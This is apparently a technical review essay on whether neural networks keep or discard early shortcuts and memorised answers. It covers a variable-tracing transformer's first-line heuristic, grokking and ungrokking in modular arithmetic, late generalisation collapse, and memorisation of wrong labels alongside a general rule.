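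Wu and colleagues had more success locating the information that the tracing procedure stores. They used linear classifiers to pick 10 of the residual stream's 256 directions for digits and 26 for variable names. Swapping only the digit directions had the predicted effect in 92.17% of cases, and swapping only the name directions had it in 87.08%. The network thus stores names and values separately, which the procedure needs in order to look up one by the other.

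The network does not seem to keep a full table of every variable's value in one place. Linear probes at the ends of lines recovered at most 30.87% of the assigned values and at most 8.90% of complete tables. Wu and colleagues suggest that the network tracks only the variables relevant to the answer, but this can't be true of the tokens before the query. Tokens in this network can't attend to later ones, so the computation at the q on line 6 is the same whether the last line asks for z or m and must support either answer.

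This restriction also makes the two routes easier to interpret. The query comes after the assignment lines, so if the network treats a chain from line 1 differently within those lines, it must be responding to where the chain starts.

### One early rule kept, another largely dropped

The finished network's direct route from line 1 looks like the early heuristic, but it could have developed later. Wu and colleagues therefore repeated the swaps on saved checkpoints. To measure the early rules, they swapped the stream at the colon after layer 1. To measure tracing, they swapped it at the right-hand sides in layers 6 to 9 and at the queried variable in layer 10.

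Once the rule had appeared, swaps at the colon succeeded more than 80% of the time for the rest of training on programs with an answer on line 1. The network also learned to trace variables during this period, but it mostly kept using the direct route on these programs. This is the best evidence that the shortcut survived. However, the measurements follow a position in the network rather than a set of heads, so different heads may have taken over the copying during training.

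Tracing developed in stages. For one-hop programs, the swaps began to work at the digit's own token in layer 6 and then at the queried variable in layer 10, with high success rates by step 60,000. Two-hop programs followed the same pattern later. In three- and four-hop programs, the corresponding positions became active even later and had weaker effects.

The network appears to have kept the first-line shortcut but largely dropped the line-2 heuristic. Early in training, when the answer came from line 2, swapping the colon's stream after layer 1 often changed the answer, but this effect faded. According to the figure caption, the network used the heuristic "only in the initial phase".

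The paper's caption and main text differ on which programs this plot covers. According to the caption, the answer is on line 2, but the main text describes the programs as those whose answer is not on line 1, which would include lines 3 to 16. The caption is more plausible because the neighbouring plots already cover line 1 and everything after line 2. Wu and colleagues' second version of the paper doesn't resolve the discrepancy, since it only added a link to the abstract.

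A likely reason that training kept only the line-1 heuristic is that the line-2 heuristic was less useful. Line 2 holds a digit in only about 30% of the programs that the generator first produces, and when it does, the two rules usually give different answers. The line-1 heuristic always has a digit to copy, and that digit is often right. Training may therefore have suppressed the line-2 heuristic more strongly, but nobody has tested this, for example by changing how often line 2 holds the answer.

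The swaps also don't prove that the line-2 heuristic is gone, because a component could still slightly raise the score of the number on line 2 without changing the success rate. The evidence shows only that the heuristic stopped deciding the answer, which could mean that it was replaced, weakly overridden or left dormant.

### Unfamiliar lengths and longer chains

The network's accuracy on answers from line 1 falls sharply when a program's length differs from the 16 lines used in training. Wu and colleagues attribute this to a heuristic that works only for programs of that length.

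Such a heuristic might fail on programs of a different length because it relies on a fixed distance. Each line has four tokens, including the line break, so the digit on line 1 is always 64 tokens before the final colon in a 16-line program. The network uses rotary position embeddings, which make attention depend on the distance between tokens. A head could therefore learn to attend about 64 tokens back without learning to find the first line. In a 12-line program, the digit is only 48 tokens back, so the head would attend to the wrong position. This explanation fits the results, but Wu and colleagues did not test it.

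In the length test, accuracy dropped on programs whose chains start on line 1, so tracing must either skip these chains or contribute too little to outweigh a wrong digit. If the network traced every chain and used the first-line number only as additional support, tracing would still have found the right digit when copying failed at an unfamiliar length. One would expect this result from how the network learned. By the time tracing developed, the line-1 heuristic already gave the right answer to most of these programs, so training had little error left to correct on them.

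Answers on line 2 or later stayed accurate across most program lengths. This counts against the idea that tracing reuses the result of the first-line rule, because tracing should then have failed at the same lengths as the rule. The two could still share smaller parts, such as a component that recognises digits. Testing this would require ablating the direct route and checking whether answers further down the program become less accurate.

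Wu and colleagues also tested chains of up to 13 hops, though the network had seen at most four in training. Accuracy remained high for answers further down the program, which is strong evidence that the network learned a procedure for following references rather than a separate solution for each familiar chain length. For answers on line 1, accuracy fell as the chains grew.

They think the network uses the same shallow heuristic here, but a rule that only copies the number on line 1 should be as accurate after 13 hops as after two. Longer chains need not move line 1 farther away either, since a 13-hop chain fits into a 16-line program. If the test programs kept their usual length, the fall in accuracy suggests that something in the later layers affects whether the copied number becomes the answer, and that this effect depends on the chain. The shortcut in the finished network would then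 no longer be the simple rule that the network followed at step 1,200.

The paper is again inconsistent about line 2. According to the text on longer chains, accuracy is high whenever the answer lies beyond the first line, but the figure caption says it falls for answers on line 1 or line 2. If the caption is right, the network may still treat line 2 specially, even though the direct route no longer decides those answers. The length test shows no sign of this, since accuracy stayed high there for answers on line 2.

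The longest chains also allow only a limited comparison. In a 16-line program, a 13-hop chain has to start on one of the first four lines, so the 13-hop answers in an "after line 2" group would all come from lines 3 and 4.

### Whether tracing overrides the first-line rule

If tracing overrides the first-line rule, the number on line 1 should still gain some score in programs where it is the wrong answer. The swaps by Wu and colleagues could not detect this, because the source program always changes the root of the queried chain. When the query is z, the source has a new digit on line 3, but line 1 still reads `a = 4`. If the colon's stream contains a copy of the 4 after layer 1, the swap replaces it with another 4. The answer therefore stays the same whether the 4 strongly affects the output, has no effect or is absent from the stream.

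The timing gives an indirect reason to think the network copies the 4 anyway. The number from line 1 reaches the colon after layer 1, but most of the tracing happens in layers 6 to 9, so the network generally copies the number before it has traced the chain to its start. Unless some rough cue switches the copying off, it should happen for z as well as for m, and the later layers then have to deal with a wrong number.

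Tracing could override the first-line shortcut by outweighing it. In the simplest arrangement, the number on line 1 is the default answer, and tracing adds a larger score for a number found further down. If a chain starts on line 1, tracing adds little and the default stands. This would explain the two routes and the failures at unfamiliar lengths, where the network copies the wrong default and tracing does not correct it. It could also explain the failures on long chains, if tracing sometimes returns a wrong number for them.

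But the later layers could also erase the copied 4 whenever tracing finds another number. The first-line rule would then have no influence on the final scores for z, so it would be dormant in those cases rather than overridden. The network would still use the same two routes and could fail on the same unfamiliar programs.

One of the tools in Variable Scope converts the residual stream into digit scores at each layer, and Wu and colleagues use it to compare the right answer with the number on line 1. The site's guide points out a "competition" between the two signals, which suggests that the first-line number has a raised score somewhere inside the network when another answer is correct. This evidence is only observational, however, and a number that scores well in the middle layers may lose its influence before the output.

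Applying the previous section's line-1 swap to the colon's stream after layer 1 would show whether tracing overrides the shortcut or a later layer erases the number. With the query z and `a = 5` in the source, tracing overrides the shortcut if the final score for 5 rises, and a later layer erases the number if the score rises only in the middle layers. Repeating the test with an irrelevant digit on another line would show whether the network treats line 1 differently or is slightly sensitive to every digit in the program.

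Until someone runs this test, the results support division of labour better than override. Variable Scope describes tracing as "causally influential primarily when these simpler heuristics would produce incorrect results". That description fits the swaps, which show that different routes determine the answer for different programs. It doesn't cover what happens to the first-line number when the model gives a different answer.

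### Other training runs and work since 2025

Wu and colleagues trained the network six times, each from different random initial weights. All six runs went through the same three phases, with similar transition points and small differences in speed. The causal analysis covers only one of these runs. The other five may also have kept the line-1 heuristic and dropped the line-2 heuristic, but this can't be confirmed from their accuracy curves. Testing those networks on shorter and longer programs would show whether they have the same weakness on line 1, without requiring any swaps.

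No replication of the line-1 result appears to have been published by October 2026. Several related studies bear on why such a shortcut forms and how general the pattern might be.

Zhao and Du propose a reason why networks learn to follow references late. An attention head gives each earlier token a score and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. Suppose a token that belongs to a common surface pattern has the score s₁ and the token that the head should attend to has the lower score s₂. If the first dominates, the second gets a weight of roughly

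A₂ ≈ e^−(s₁ − s₂)

The training signal that would raise s₂ is proportional to the weight A₂. With a gap of 5, A₂ is about 0.007, so the head receives almost no signal to attend to the right token. Learning speeds up only when the surface pattern has less influence on where the head attends.

To test this, Zhao and Du trained a small transformer on synthetic code. When they blocked the training signal from separators such as the equals sign, the network learned to use variables sooner. When they added noise to the signal from the variables, it learned to do so later. These results support the view that learning surface patterns competes with learning to follow references early in training.

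The variable-tracing network's line-1 route remained strong while tracing developed, so a network does not have to weaken its shortcut before it can learn the general procedure. This is compatible with the suppression in this formula, which acts within a single attention head. One head can keep copying from line 1 in an early layer while others learn to trace in layers 6 to 11. Also, the surface patterns that Zhao and Du manipulated were punctuation and keywords, whereas the line-1 shortcut is a rule that already answers half the programs.

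*Assign and Add* (2026) examines small transformers that must look up variables and then add their values in modular arithmetic. The networks learned addition first and were almost perfect on sums without variables while still learning to look variables up. Here, too, an early ability remains useful after a later one develops. The survival of the first-line rule is more surprising, though, because that rule gives wrong answers to many programs, while addition is a correct part of the full task and the network never has to correct it.

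Pretrained language models may have a comparable default. *Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It* (2026) studies how such models follow chains of references in their input, and cites the variable-tracing network as a close precedent. It distinguishes the models' default short computation from a longer relay along the chain. A small trained edit can bring out the longer relay while the original weights stay frozen. The comparison is loose, because stopping after a few steps differs from copying from a fixed line, but it suggests that a model's usual behaviour can understate how far it can follow a chain.

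Changing the training data might prevent the first-line rule from forming. In *More Layers Unlock 2n Transformer Context Depth with Divide and Conquer*, each program interleaves four chains over 150 assignments, and the network must give the value of every variable, not just one at the end, so no single line can supply most of the answers. According to the post, using more chains keeps the network from relying on heuristics, and its best model, with five layers and two heads per layer, reached 97.65% accuracy. The post reports no comparison that varies only the number of chains, so it is unclear how much of the effect comes from the chains and how much from scoring every variable.

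## Modular arithmetic: memorisation removed after grokking

The main evidence for replacement comes from small networks that learned modular arithmetic. These networks first memorised the training examples, then learned a general mechanism that made memorisation redundant on every one of them. Weight decay was also strong enough to shrink unused weights within a few thousand steps. Neither was true of the variable-tracing network that kept its first-line rule.

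### Addition on a circle

In addition modulo 113, 60 + 70 gives 17. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of inputs. Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of them, about 3,830, and tested it on the rest. They used the whole training set at every step and a weight-decay coefficient of 1. The network soon answered every training pair correctly but took about 10,000 steps to get nearly all the unseen pairs right. In the original grokking experiments, Power and colleagues found that networks trained on smaller datasets needed more training before they generalised.

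A memorised answer can help with at most one other pair. If the network ignores the order of the numbers, the answer to 60 + 70 also covers 70 + 60. About 30% of the unseen pairs appear in the training set in reverse order. The remaining 70% are conflict inputs whether or not the network ignores order. Accuracy on them shows whether memorisation still decides the answers, but not whether it still contributes to the scores.

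Nanda and colleagues worked out from the weights how the finished network adds. It treats each number as an angle on a circle. For a frequency k, the number a becomes the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113, and the network represents it by its sine and cosine. The attention heads and the feed-forward block then combine the two numbers using standard identities such as

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

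The last step gives each candidate answer c a logit that is roughly a weighted sum, over several frequencies, of

cos(w(a + b − c))

If c is the right answer, a + b − c is 0 or 113, so every cosine is 1. The network used five *key frequencies* (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). A single frequency would barely separate some wrong answers from the right one. At k = 14, for example, an answer that is too high by eight gets a cosine of 0.998. If all five frequencies count equally, the right answer scores 5 and this one only about 1.4.

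Ablations confirmed that the network depends on these frequencies. Removing any one of the five from the logits raised the loss considerably, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%, from about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 0.7 × 10⁻⁷. Something outside the key frequencies was still making the finished network's predictions very slightly worse. This could be a remnant of memorisation or imprecision in the algorithm, but the loss is so low that it has little effect on the answers.

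### Restricted and excluded loss

Nanda and colleagues tracked the two solutions separately during training by writing the logits for all pairs as a sum of waves in a and b. *Restricted loss* is the network's loss when only the general algorithm's waves at the five key frequencies remain, so it measures how well the general mechanism works alone. *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training pairs, where memorisation can help, when only those frequencies are removed. A table of memorised answers has no regular pattern, so its contribution should be spread over many frequencies and survive the removal of five.

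Excluded loss is an ablation of the general mechanism, like disabling the tracing heads in the invented program. It acts on the final logits, so no later component can compensate for what was removed. But researchers must first find the key frequencies in the trained network, and these vary between networks. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes in its review of earlier work that changing the training settings can produce different circuits for the same task.

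The two measures divide training into three phases:

| Phase | Steps | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | Falls | Stays high | Stays high | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Stays low | Stays high | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Stays low | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

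The rise in excluded loss during circuit formation is the clearest sign that memorisation weakened. For 8,000 steps, the network's answers hardly changed, but it relied less and less on memorisation. Excluded loss had levelled off by the time test loss dropped, so most of the shift away from memorisation on the training pairs had already happened.

By the cleanup phase, only the effect of memorisation on unseen pairs remained to be removed. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes this effect as noise that hampers the general algorithm until cleanup. The sudden jump in accuracy therefore comes near the end of a gradual process in which the general algorithm replaces memorisation.

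The sum of squared weights fell slowly during circuit formation and sharply during cleanup, as one would expect if weight decay drove both. Nanda and colleagues also found that their networks did not grok without weight decay or some other form of regularisation, and that weaker decay delayed grokking considerably. This is good evidence that decay causes grokking. Decay can remove the memorisation here because the training labels are all correct. If some were wrong, the network would have to keep memorising those.

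Varma and colleagues instead split the logits into the part that has the form of the general algorithm, at any frequency, and the rest, which they counted as memorisation. In one randomly picked run, training accuracy was perfect by step 200. The general mechanism's score for the right answer overtook the memorised score by about step 1,500, and by step 4,000 the memorised score was close to zero. Test loss continued to fall, probably because memorisation was still raising the scores of wrong answers on unseen pairs.

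Varma and colleagues caution that this method tends to underestimate memorisation. The memorised and general solutions both raise the scores of the correct answers on the training pairs, so the method can count some of the memorised score as part of the general algorithm. This makes the near-zero score weaker evidence that memorisation was removed. Excluded loss is less affected because it removes only five frequencies.

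It is also unclear how separate the memorising and general solutions are. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes grokking in two-layer networks as weight decay pruning unneeded frequencies from an imperfect wave-like representation. If that is right, the general solution keeps part of the early one, which is closer to reuse than to replacement.

*Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (Prakash and Martin, 2026) reports a compatible result. At a checkpoint before the transition, the strongest frequencies in the network's number codes were already the ones that dominated afterwards. But the network got 13% of unseen pairs right at that checkpoint, when guessing would give less than 1%, so the general mechanism had probably begun to form. The memorised answers can disappear even if the number codes that supported them remain useful.

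### When weight decay removes a solution completely

Varma and colleagues argue that training shifts the network towards the more efficient circuit, memorising or general, meaning the one that needs smaller weights to produce the same output. This can happen because the loss on the training pairs depends only on the two circuits' combined output. Whether the other circuit disappears entirely depends on how a circuit's output grows with its weights.

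Suppose a circuit whose weights have norm n (the square root of the sum of their squares) produces the logit

o = c·nᵏ

Here c is the circuit's efficiency, and k describes how steeply the logit grows when all the weights grow together. In a simple feed-forward network without bias terms, k is the number of layers, since scaling every weight by s scales the output by s once per layer. To produce a logit of o, the circuit needs a norm of (o/c)^(1/k). Weight decay penalises the square of the norm, so apart from a constant,

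penalty = (o/c)^(2/k)

If the two circuits use separate weights, their penalties add up. The best way to split a fixed total logit between them depends on how much the penalty rises when one circuit supplies slightly more:

slope = (2/k) · c^(−2/k) · o^(2/k − 1)

When k is below 2, the last exponent is positive, so the slope is zero at o = 0. A tiny logit from the memorising circuit then costs almost nothing, and the best split always includes some memorisation. The two circuits are in balance when their slopes are equal, which gives

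o_gen / o_mem = (c_gen / c_mem)^(2/(2 − k))

When k is 2, each circuit has a constant slope, so the more efficient one should supply the whole logit. When k is above 2, the slope falls as the logit grows, so strengthening a circuit adds less penalty the stronger it already is. The more efficient circuit should again supply the whole logit.

Suppose the general circuit needs a norm of 1 to produce a logit of 1, and the memorising circuit needs a norm of 2 for the same logit. Together they must produce a logit of 9. The table gives the total penalty for four ways of splitting that logit between them.

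| Logit from general circuit / memorising circuit | k = 1.2 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 / 0 | 38.9 | 9 | 4.3 |
| 8 / 1 | 36 | 12 | 8 |
| 4.5 / 4.5 | 61.3 | 22.5 | 13.6 |
| 0 / 9 | 155.8 | 36 | 17.3 |

With k = 1.2, an 8 to 1 split gives the lowest penalty, 36, and removing the remaining memorisation would raise it to 38.9. With k = 2 or 3, removing all the memorisation gives the lowest penalty.

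Varma and colleagues prove that the same threshold holds for any number of circuits, and extend it to penalties other than the squared norm. They assume that all circuits produce the same logits on the training data and that training can strengthen each one separately. The example's norms of 1 and 2 and its value of k = 1.2 come from the simulation they use to show that their account can produce grokking.

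In that simulation, the memorising circuit makes confident wrong predictions on unseen inputs. According to the formula, it should still contribute a ninth of the logit, and the general circuit the other eight ninths. Test accuracy would be perfect, but the general circuit would be overriding the memorising circuit rather than replacing it. So the paper's own demonstration of grokking doesn't require the early solution to disappear.

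Real networks probably have a higher k. In the transformer that Nanda and colleagues trained, a number passes through at least four weight matrices before reaching the logits, so k would be around 4 and the formula would predict full removal. But circuits in a real network share weights, and memorisation may consist of many small pieces that require different weight norms. The formula therefore explains why full removal is possible but can't establish that it happened.

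### Returning to memorisation on smaller datasets

The efficiency account also predicts that a network can go back to memorising, because memorisation becomes more efficient with fewer examples. Below a critical dataset size, it should be more efficient than the general algorithm.

Varma and colleagues first measured how large a network's weights had to be to produce a given logit. They trained some networks on random labels, so that they could only memorise, and others on large datasets, so that they relied almost entirely on the general mechanism. The memorising networks needed larger weights as the dataset grew, while the generalising networks did not. The results varied widely between runs, though, and some memorising networks needed smaller weights than some generalising ones.

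Varma and colleagues then trained a network on all 12,769 pairs and continued training it on a small subset. The general mechanism still gave the right answer for every remaining pair, so the network had no errors to correct. Yet when the subset was small enough, accuracy on the removed pairs fell to nearly zero, which they call *ungrokking*. The drop was sharp and occurred at almost the same subset size for different strengths of weight decay. They had predicted this, because the strength of decay affects both circuits alike and should not change which one is more efficient. They found similar results on many other arithmetic and symmetry tasks.

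Ungrokking is some of the strongest evidence for the account, since few other explanations would predict that a network abandons a perfect solution merely because it has less data. The network most likely formed its memorised answers during the second stage of training, because memorising all 12,769 pairs in the first stage would have been very inefficient. Ungrokking therefore doesn't show that old memorised answers survived.

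Near the critical dataset size, the two solutions can coexist. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs, and at least six finished with middling accuracy on unseen pairs. Many others stayed at that level for millions of steps before they generalised fully. One network, trained on 1,532 pairs, reached about 55% after 8 million steps, stayed there for 10 million more, and then rose to 100%. Varma and colleagues think this final rise happened because the network learned a more efficient version of the general mechanism.

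The critical size also depends on a network's history. A network that started from random weights reached about 70% accuracy with around 2,000 pairs, whereas networks that had already generalised stayed at that level with only 800 to 1,000. Varma and colleagues accept that a single critical size is an oversimplification. In all these runs, the general algorithm replaced memorisation only when the training set was large enough to make memorisation uncompetitive.

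### A dense subnetwork gives way to a sparse one

Merrill and colleagues found a comparable shift, from a dense subnetwork to a sparse one, in sparse parity. In this task, the network must determine whether a few particular positions in a string of bits contain an odd or even number of ones. The sparse subnetwork, which had relatively few neurons, produced the logits that generalised, and it grew as the network grokked.

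This result makes the idea of competing circuits more plausible, because the circuits correspond to different neurons and not just to different patterns in the logits. But a growing sparse subnetwork could come to determine the answers even if the dense one has not weakened, so its dominance is weaker evidence of replacement than the rise in excluded loss. The pattern may also be specific to small networks trained from scratch, since Bhaskar and colleagues looked for competing subnetworks in the language model BERT and did not find them.

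### Model size and weight decay

A network can only replace a memorised solution if it forms one first, and Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, found that smaller models often do not. They trained two-layer transformers of many sizes on half of all modular division equations. The smallest models learned neither the training equations nor the held-out ones. Somewhat larger models generalised without a delay, and only models above a certain size memorised first in every run.

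Song and Ye trained their models on random labels to estimate how much they could store. Larger models memorised these labels much faster, and consistent grokking began at roughly the size where memorising became faster than generalising. Storage capacity was a worse guide to this size, because models with more than enough capacity to store all the training answers still generalised immediately.

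From these measurements, Song and Ye also predicted that no model size would consistently grok when the modulus was above about 168. At 197 and 199, none of the sizes they tried showed a delay in all ten runs. The lack of a delay does not rule out memorisation, and Song and Ye acknowledge that some may take place while the network is learning to generalise.

Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, trained feed-forward networks without attention on modular addition and division, varying the weight decay, learning rate, network width and amount of data across 384 runs. Nearly all the networks with a weight-decay coefficient of 1 or more generalised within 150,000 steps, compared with fewer than 60% of those with a coefficient of 0.1. Kataria also tracked the weights in 20 runs. In all 14 of these where generalisation came long after memorisation, the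 weight norm had shrunk by the time the network generalised, typically to 42% of its value at memorisation.

Kataria suggests that memorisation is stable below a weight decay coefficient of about 1, however long training continues. The experiment stopped at 150,000 steps, so it can't show this. Power and colleagues saw a network generalise after close to a million steps with no weight decay, so some of the networks that hadn't generalised may have needed more training. The variable-tracing network's coefficient was a thousandth of the lowest in these runs, so its surviving shortcut does not contradict the results on modular arithmetic.

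Evidence from other tasks is more indirect. Liang and Li (2025), in *Grokked Models Are Better Unlearners*, tried to make image classifiers and a language model forget selected training examples. The unlearning methods worked better on networks that had gone through a late rise in test accuracy than on earlier copies of the same networks. For one image classifier, accuracy on the examples to be forgotten fell to 3.7%, compared with 25.1% for the earlier copy. This suggests that late training organises information so that it is easier to remove selectively. It doesn't show that the memorised examples had already gone. The earlier copies were also chosen for good test accuracy, so they had not only memorised the training data.

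### Late collapse of generalisation

Generalisation can also break down without any change to the training set. Prakash and Martin trained a feed-forward network on 1,000 images of handwritten digits and a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, both for far longer than usual. Both networks memorised and then generalised. Much later, their test accuracy fell while training accuracy stayed at 100%, a phase they call *anti-grokking*.

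The abstract describes this as a collapse "back to chance", but the paper's figures show a smaller decline. Average test accuracy fell from 97% to 68% on modular addition, where chance is below 1%, and to about 50% on the digits, where chance is 10%.

The efficiency account applies to networks trained with weight decay, so it does not cover this collapse. Prakash and Martin used no weight decay in their main experiment on digits, which ran for 10 million steps, and adding it with a coefficient of 0.01 left only a slight later decline. They list no weight decay for the modular-addition runs and describe the collapse in general as happening without it. So the result doesn't show that memorisation returns after weight decay has removed it. The early memorised answers may never have been removed from these networks.

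On modular addition, the network still computed the general rule after the collapse, with much larger logits. Prakash and Martin grouped the logits by how far each candidate was from the right answer and averaged each group over all pairs. The averages had the same main frequencies as before the collapse, and their strongest wave was nearly seven times as high. But the network's codes for the input numbers had lost their regular structure. Six frequencies accounted for 89% of the codes' strength at the peak of generalisation and only 12% after the collapse.

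Something else must have been overriding the rule on unseen pairs. In the checkpoint they analysed most closely, the network got 40% of these pairs wrong but every training pair right. Errors unrelated to training would have affected both groups, so the network must have held some information specific to the training pairs, meaning it was still memorising or had started to again.

Prakash and Martin's main diagnostic suggests that the memorisation after the collapse is new. They shuffled the entries of each weight matrix, which destroys any learned arrangement, and checked whether its spectrum still had values far outside the range expected for a random matrix. Such outliers can remain if a few individual weights have become extremely large. They found none while the networks were first memorising or at the peak of generalisation, but after the collapse the modular-addition network had almost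 five per matrix on average.

In the digit network, the strongest pattern in the first layer also changed, from noise during early memorisation to a smooth ring and finally to shapes resembling individual digits. If the early memorisation had returned, we would expect the pattern to look like noise again. The late memorisation took a different form, so at least part of it was probably new.

The weights do not show which answers the network had memorised, however, so some of the early ones may have contributed to the collapse. The wrong answers on unseen pairs would be a better test, because a memorising network's errors on those pairs depend on how it stored the training answers. If old memorisation had come back, the collapsed network should repeat many of the wrong answers it gave before it generalised, and more of them than a second network trained from different random weights would.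 If the memorisation was new, it should repeat no more of them than the second network. Prakash and Martin do not report this comparison, or excluded loss, which could show whether memorised answers still contributed to performance on the training pairs throughout the period of good generalisation.

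## Wrong labels: memorisation kept beside a general rule

Weight decay could remove memorisation from the modular-addition networks because the general rule already gave the right answer for every training example. If some training labels are wrong, a network can fit them only by keeping them memorised. Each mislabelled example is also a conflict input, because the memorised label differs from the rule's answer.

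In *To grok or not to grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) trained a network with a single hidden layer of 500 neurons on addition modulo 97. The training set contained half of the 9,409 possible pairs, and 35% of its labels, about 1,650, were random numbers. Without weight decay or any other regularisation, the network reproduced nearly all its training labels, including the wrong ones, and still answered nearly all unseen pairs correctly.

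### Separating the neurons

The general solution to modular addition uses waves, so the weights of a neuron that contributes to it rise and fall at one frequency as the input number increases. A neuron that stores individual answers has no such regular pattern. Doshi and colleagues therefore split each neuron's weights into frequencies and computed the *inverse participation ratio*:

IPR = Σ sⱼ⁴ / (Σ sⱼ²)²

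Here sⱼ is the strength of frequency j. A neuron with one frequency scores 1, and a neuron with equal strength at all 97 scores about 0.01. In the unregularised network, the neurons fell into two groups, one with high scores and one with low.

Doshi and colleagues removed neurons one at a time to find out what each group did. When they started with the lowest-scoring neurons, the network gradually stopped reproducing the wrong labels but stayed accurate on unseen pairs and correctly labelled training pairs. When they started with the highest-scoring neurons, accuracy on unseen pairs fell, but the network still reproduced the wrong labels. Accuracy on correctly labelled training pairs also fell, though later, so the network relied on the rule for at least some pairs that it could have memorised.

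On a mislabelled pair, the network's scores had two peaks, one at the wrong label and a lower one at the true sum. The rule was still active on these pairs, but the memorised answer outweighed it. So the network doesn't simply use one group of neurons for the mislabelled pairs and another for the rest. In the variable-tracing network, the open question was whether the reverse happens, with the general mechanism overriding the shortcut.

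The two groups were not completely independent, because the low-scoring neurons also helped to cancel unwanted by-products of the wave calculation. Removing these neurons therefore had two opposing effects on the loss on unseen pairs, even where it did not change the answers.

### Weight decay, dropout and batch normalisation

Stronger weight decay shifted the balance towards the rule. The table shows what happened at three strengths.

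| Weight-decay coefficient | Unseen pairs | Wrong training labels | Scores on a mislabelled pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nearly all correct | Reproduces nearly all | Wrong label ahead of true sum |
| 5 | Nearly all correct | Reproduces some | About equal |
| 15 | Nearly all correct | Reproduces almost none | True sum far ahead |

With a coefficient of 15, training accuracy settled near 65%, the share of correct labels. The network gave the true sums for the mislabelled pairs, although it had never seen those sums as labels. High-scoring neurons had replaced almost all of its low-scoring ones. With regularisation, the network first reached high accuracy on both the training labels and unseen pairs, then stopped reproducing the wrong labels, so memorisation can coexist with the rule for a while before giving way to it.

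This weight decay is very strong. At a learning rate of 0.01, a coefficient of 15 shrinks an unused weight by 15% per step, compared with 0.1% in the modular-addition transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied. Decay has to be strong here because removing a memorised exception worsens the fit to the training data. With a coefficient of 20, the weights kept shrinking until the network lost the rule too.

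The intermediate setting provides the clearest causal evidence that the general rule overrode wrong labels the network still remembered. When Doshi and colleagues removed the high-scoring neurons from that network, it reproduced more of the wrong labels than before. At a coefficient of 15, the same ablation brought back only a few wrong labels, as one would expect if training had removed most of the memorisation.

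Dropout, which randomly switches off neurons, had a similar effect to weight decay. It favours solutions that don't depend on any single neuron. The wave solution needs only about 49 frequencies, so a network with 500 neurons can have several for each frequency. Memorised answers have less of this redundancy. With too much dropout, however, the network could learn neither the rule nor all the labels.

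Batch normalisation rescales each neuron's output over a batch of examples and then multiplies it by a learned factor. In the two-layer network, the low-scoring, memorising neurons survived even when the network no longer reproduced the wrong labels, but training had given them small factors, which weakened their output. This could be dormant memorisation, though Doshi and colleagues don't report whether raising the factors would bring the wrong labels back.

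Some of these remedies failed in other architectures. In one-layer transformers and three-layer networks, only weight decay made the network ignore the wrong labels entirely. Batch normalisation left the memorised labels in place, and dropout mostly prevented learning.

### A rule hidden by memorisation

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, found that the two solutions can also share neurons. They trained two-layer networks on addition modulo 113 with up to 80% wrong labels. They used a more common type of neuron, the ReLU, which outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise. (The neurons in the earlier experiment squared their input.)

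When 80% of the labels were wrong, the networks did badly on unseen pairs, as if they had failed to learn the rule. Liu and Lu then found the strongest frequency in each neuron's outgoing weights and deleted all other frequencies from its incoming and outgoing weights. The filtered network answered nearly all unseen pairs correctly. A second network, built from the deleted frequencies, still fitted the wrong labels but did poorly on unseen pairs.

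The filter forces every neuron to use a single wave, but it does not change how the waves line up, which also affects the answers. In the trained networks, the position of each neuron's output wave was close to the sum of the positions of its two input waves, as the known solution for squaring neurons requires. Training must have produced this alignment, so the general rule was present but overridden, even on pairs for which the network had no memorised label.

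Removing whole neurons worked much less well than filtering, whether Liu and Lu ranked them by IPR or by the largest effect each could have on the output. Filtering only the best neurons also worked less well than filtering all of them. Much of the rule was therefore in neurons that also stored wrong labels. The cleaner separation in the earlier study may partly reflect its lower share of wrong labels, since removing neurons helped Liu and Lu's networks more when fewer labels were wrong. The earlier study's squaring neurons and different loss function may also matter. When Doshi and colleagues changed either of these alone, the network needed more regularisation to generalise. They report accuracy for those runs, but not how well the neurons separated.

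### "Reason to Rote": exceptions that use the rule

In a network with one hidden layer, no hidden neuron receives another's output, so neither solution can use the other's intermediate results. A transformer with several layers allows such reuse. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) looked for it in small transformers they trained from scratch on two tasks.

The first task was adding two four-digit numbers, with 40,000 training examples. The second was answering two-step questions about invented people, such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" If Drew is Adam's mentor and Drew has a crush on Helen, the answer is Helen. Drew is the *bridge entity*, the intermediate result that links the two facts. The training data contained the individual facts and 6,400 two-step questions.

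Du and colleagues replaced between 2% and 10% of the answers with wrong ones and focused on networks trained with 5% wrong answers. In the addition task, every digit of a wrong answer differed from the corresponding digit of the true sum, so partial addition could not produce it. By the end of training, the networks reproduced nearly all the wrong labels and answered nearly all new questions correctly.

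The addition network learned the rule before it memorised the wrong labels. After 4,000 steps, it gave the true first digit for almost all the mislabelled sums. It began to memorise their wrong labels only after about 5,000 steps. The question-answering network went through the same two stages, but less completely.

The networks still computed the correct answers after memorising the wrong labels. Du and colleagues used the *logit lens*, which converts the residual stream into token scores partway through the network. Just before the last of the addition network's four layers, it gave the true first digit for about 50% of the mislabelled sums and the memorised digit for about 10%. After the last layer, the figures were about 0% and 100%. For the two-step questions, a probe recovered the true answer in over 30% of mislabelled cases, compared with 5% by chance.

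These measurements show that the correct result is present, but the network could still retrieve the wrong label independently of it. To test this, Du and colleagues removed the bridge entity from the residual stream. They trained probes to identify it, deleted the directions that the probes used, and repeated this until the probes' accuracy fell below 10%. The network then became much less likely to give the memorised answer, especially when they removed the entity at layer 2. This suggests that the network uses the bridge entity, such as Adam's mentor, to retrieve the wrong label, rather than relying on the wording of the question alone.

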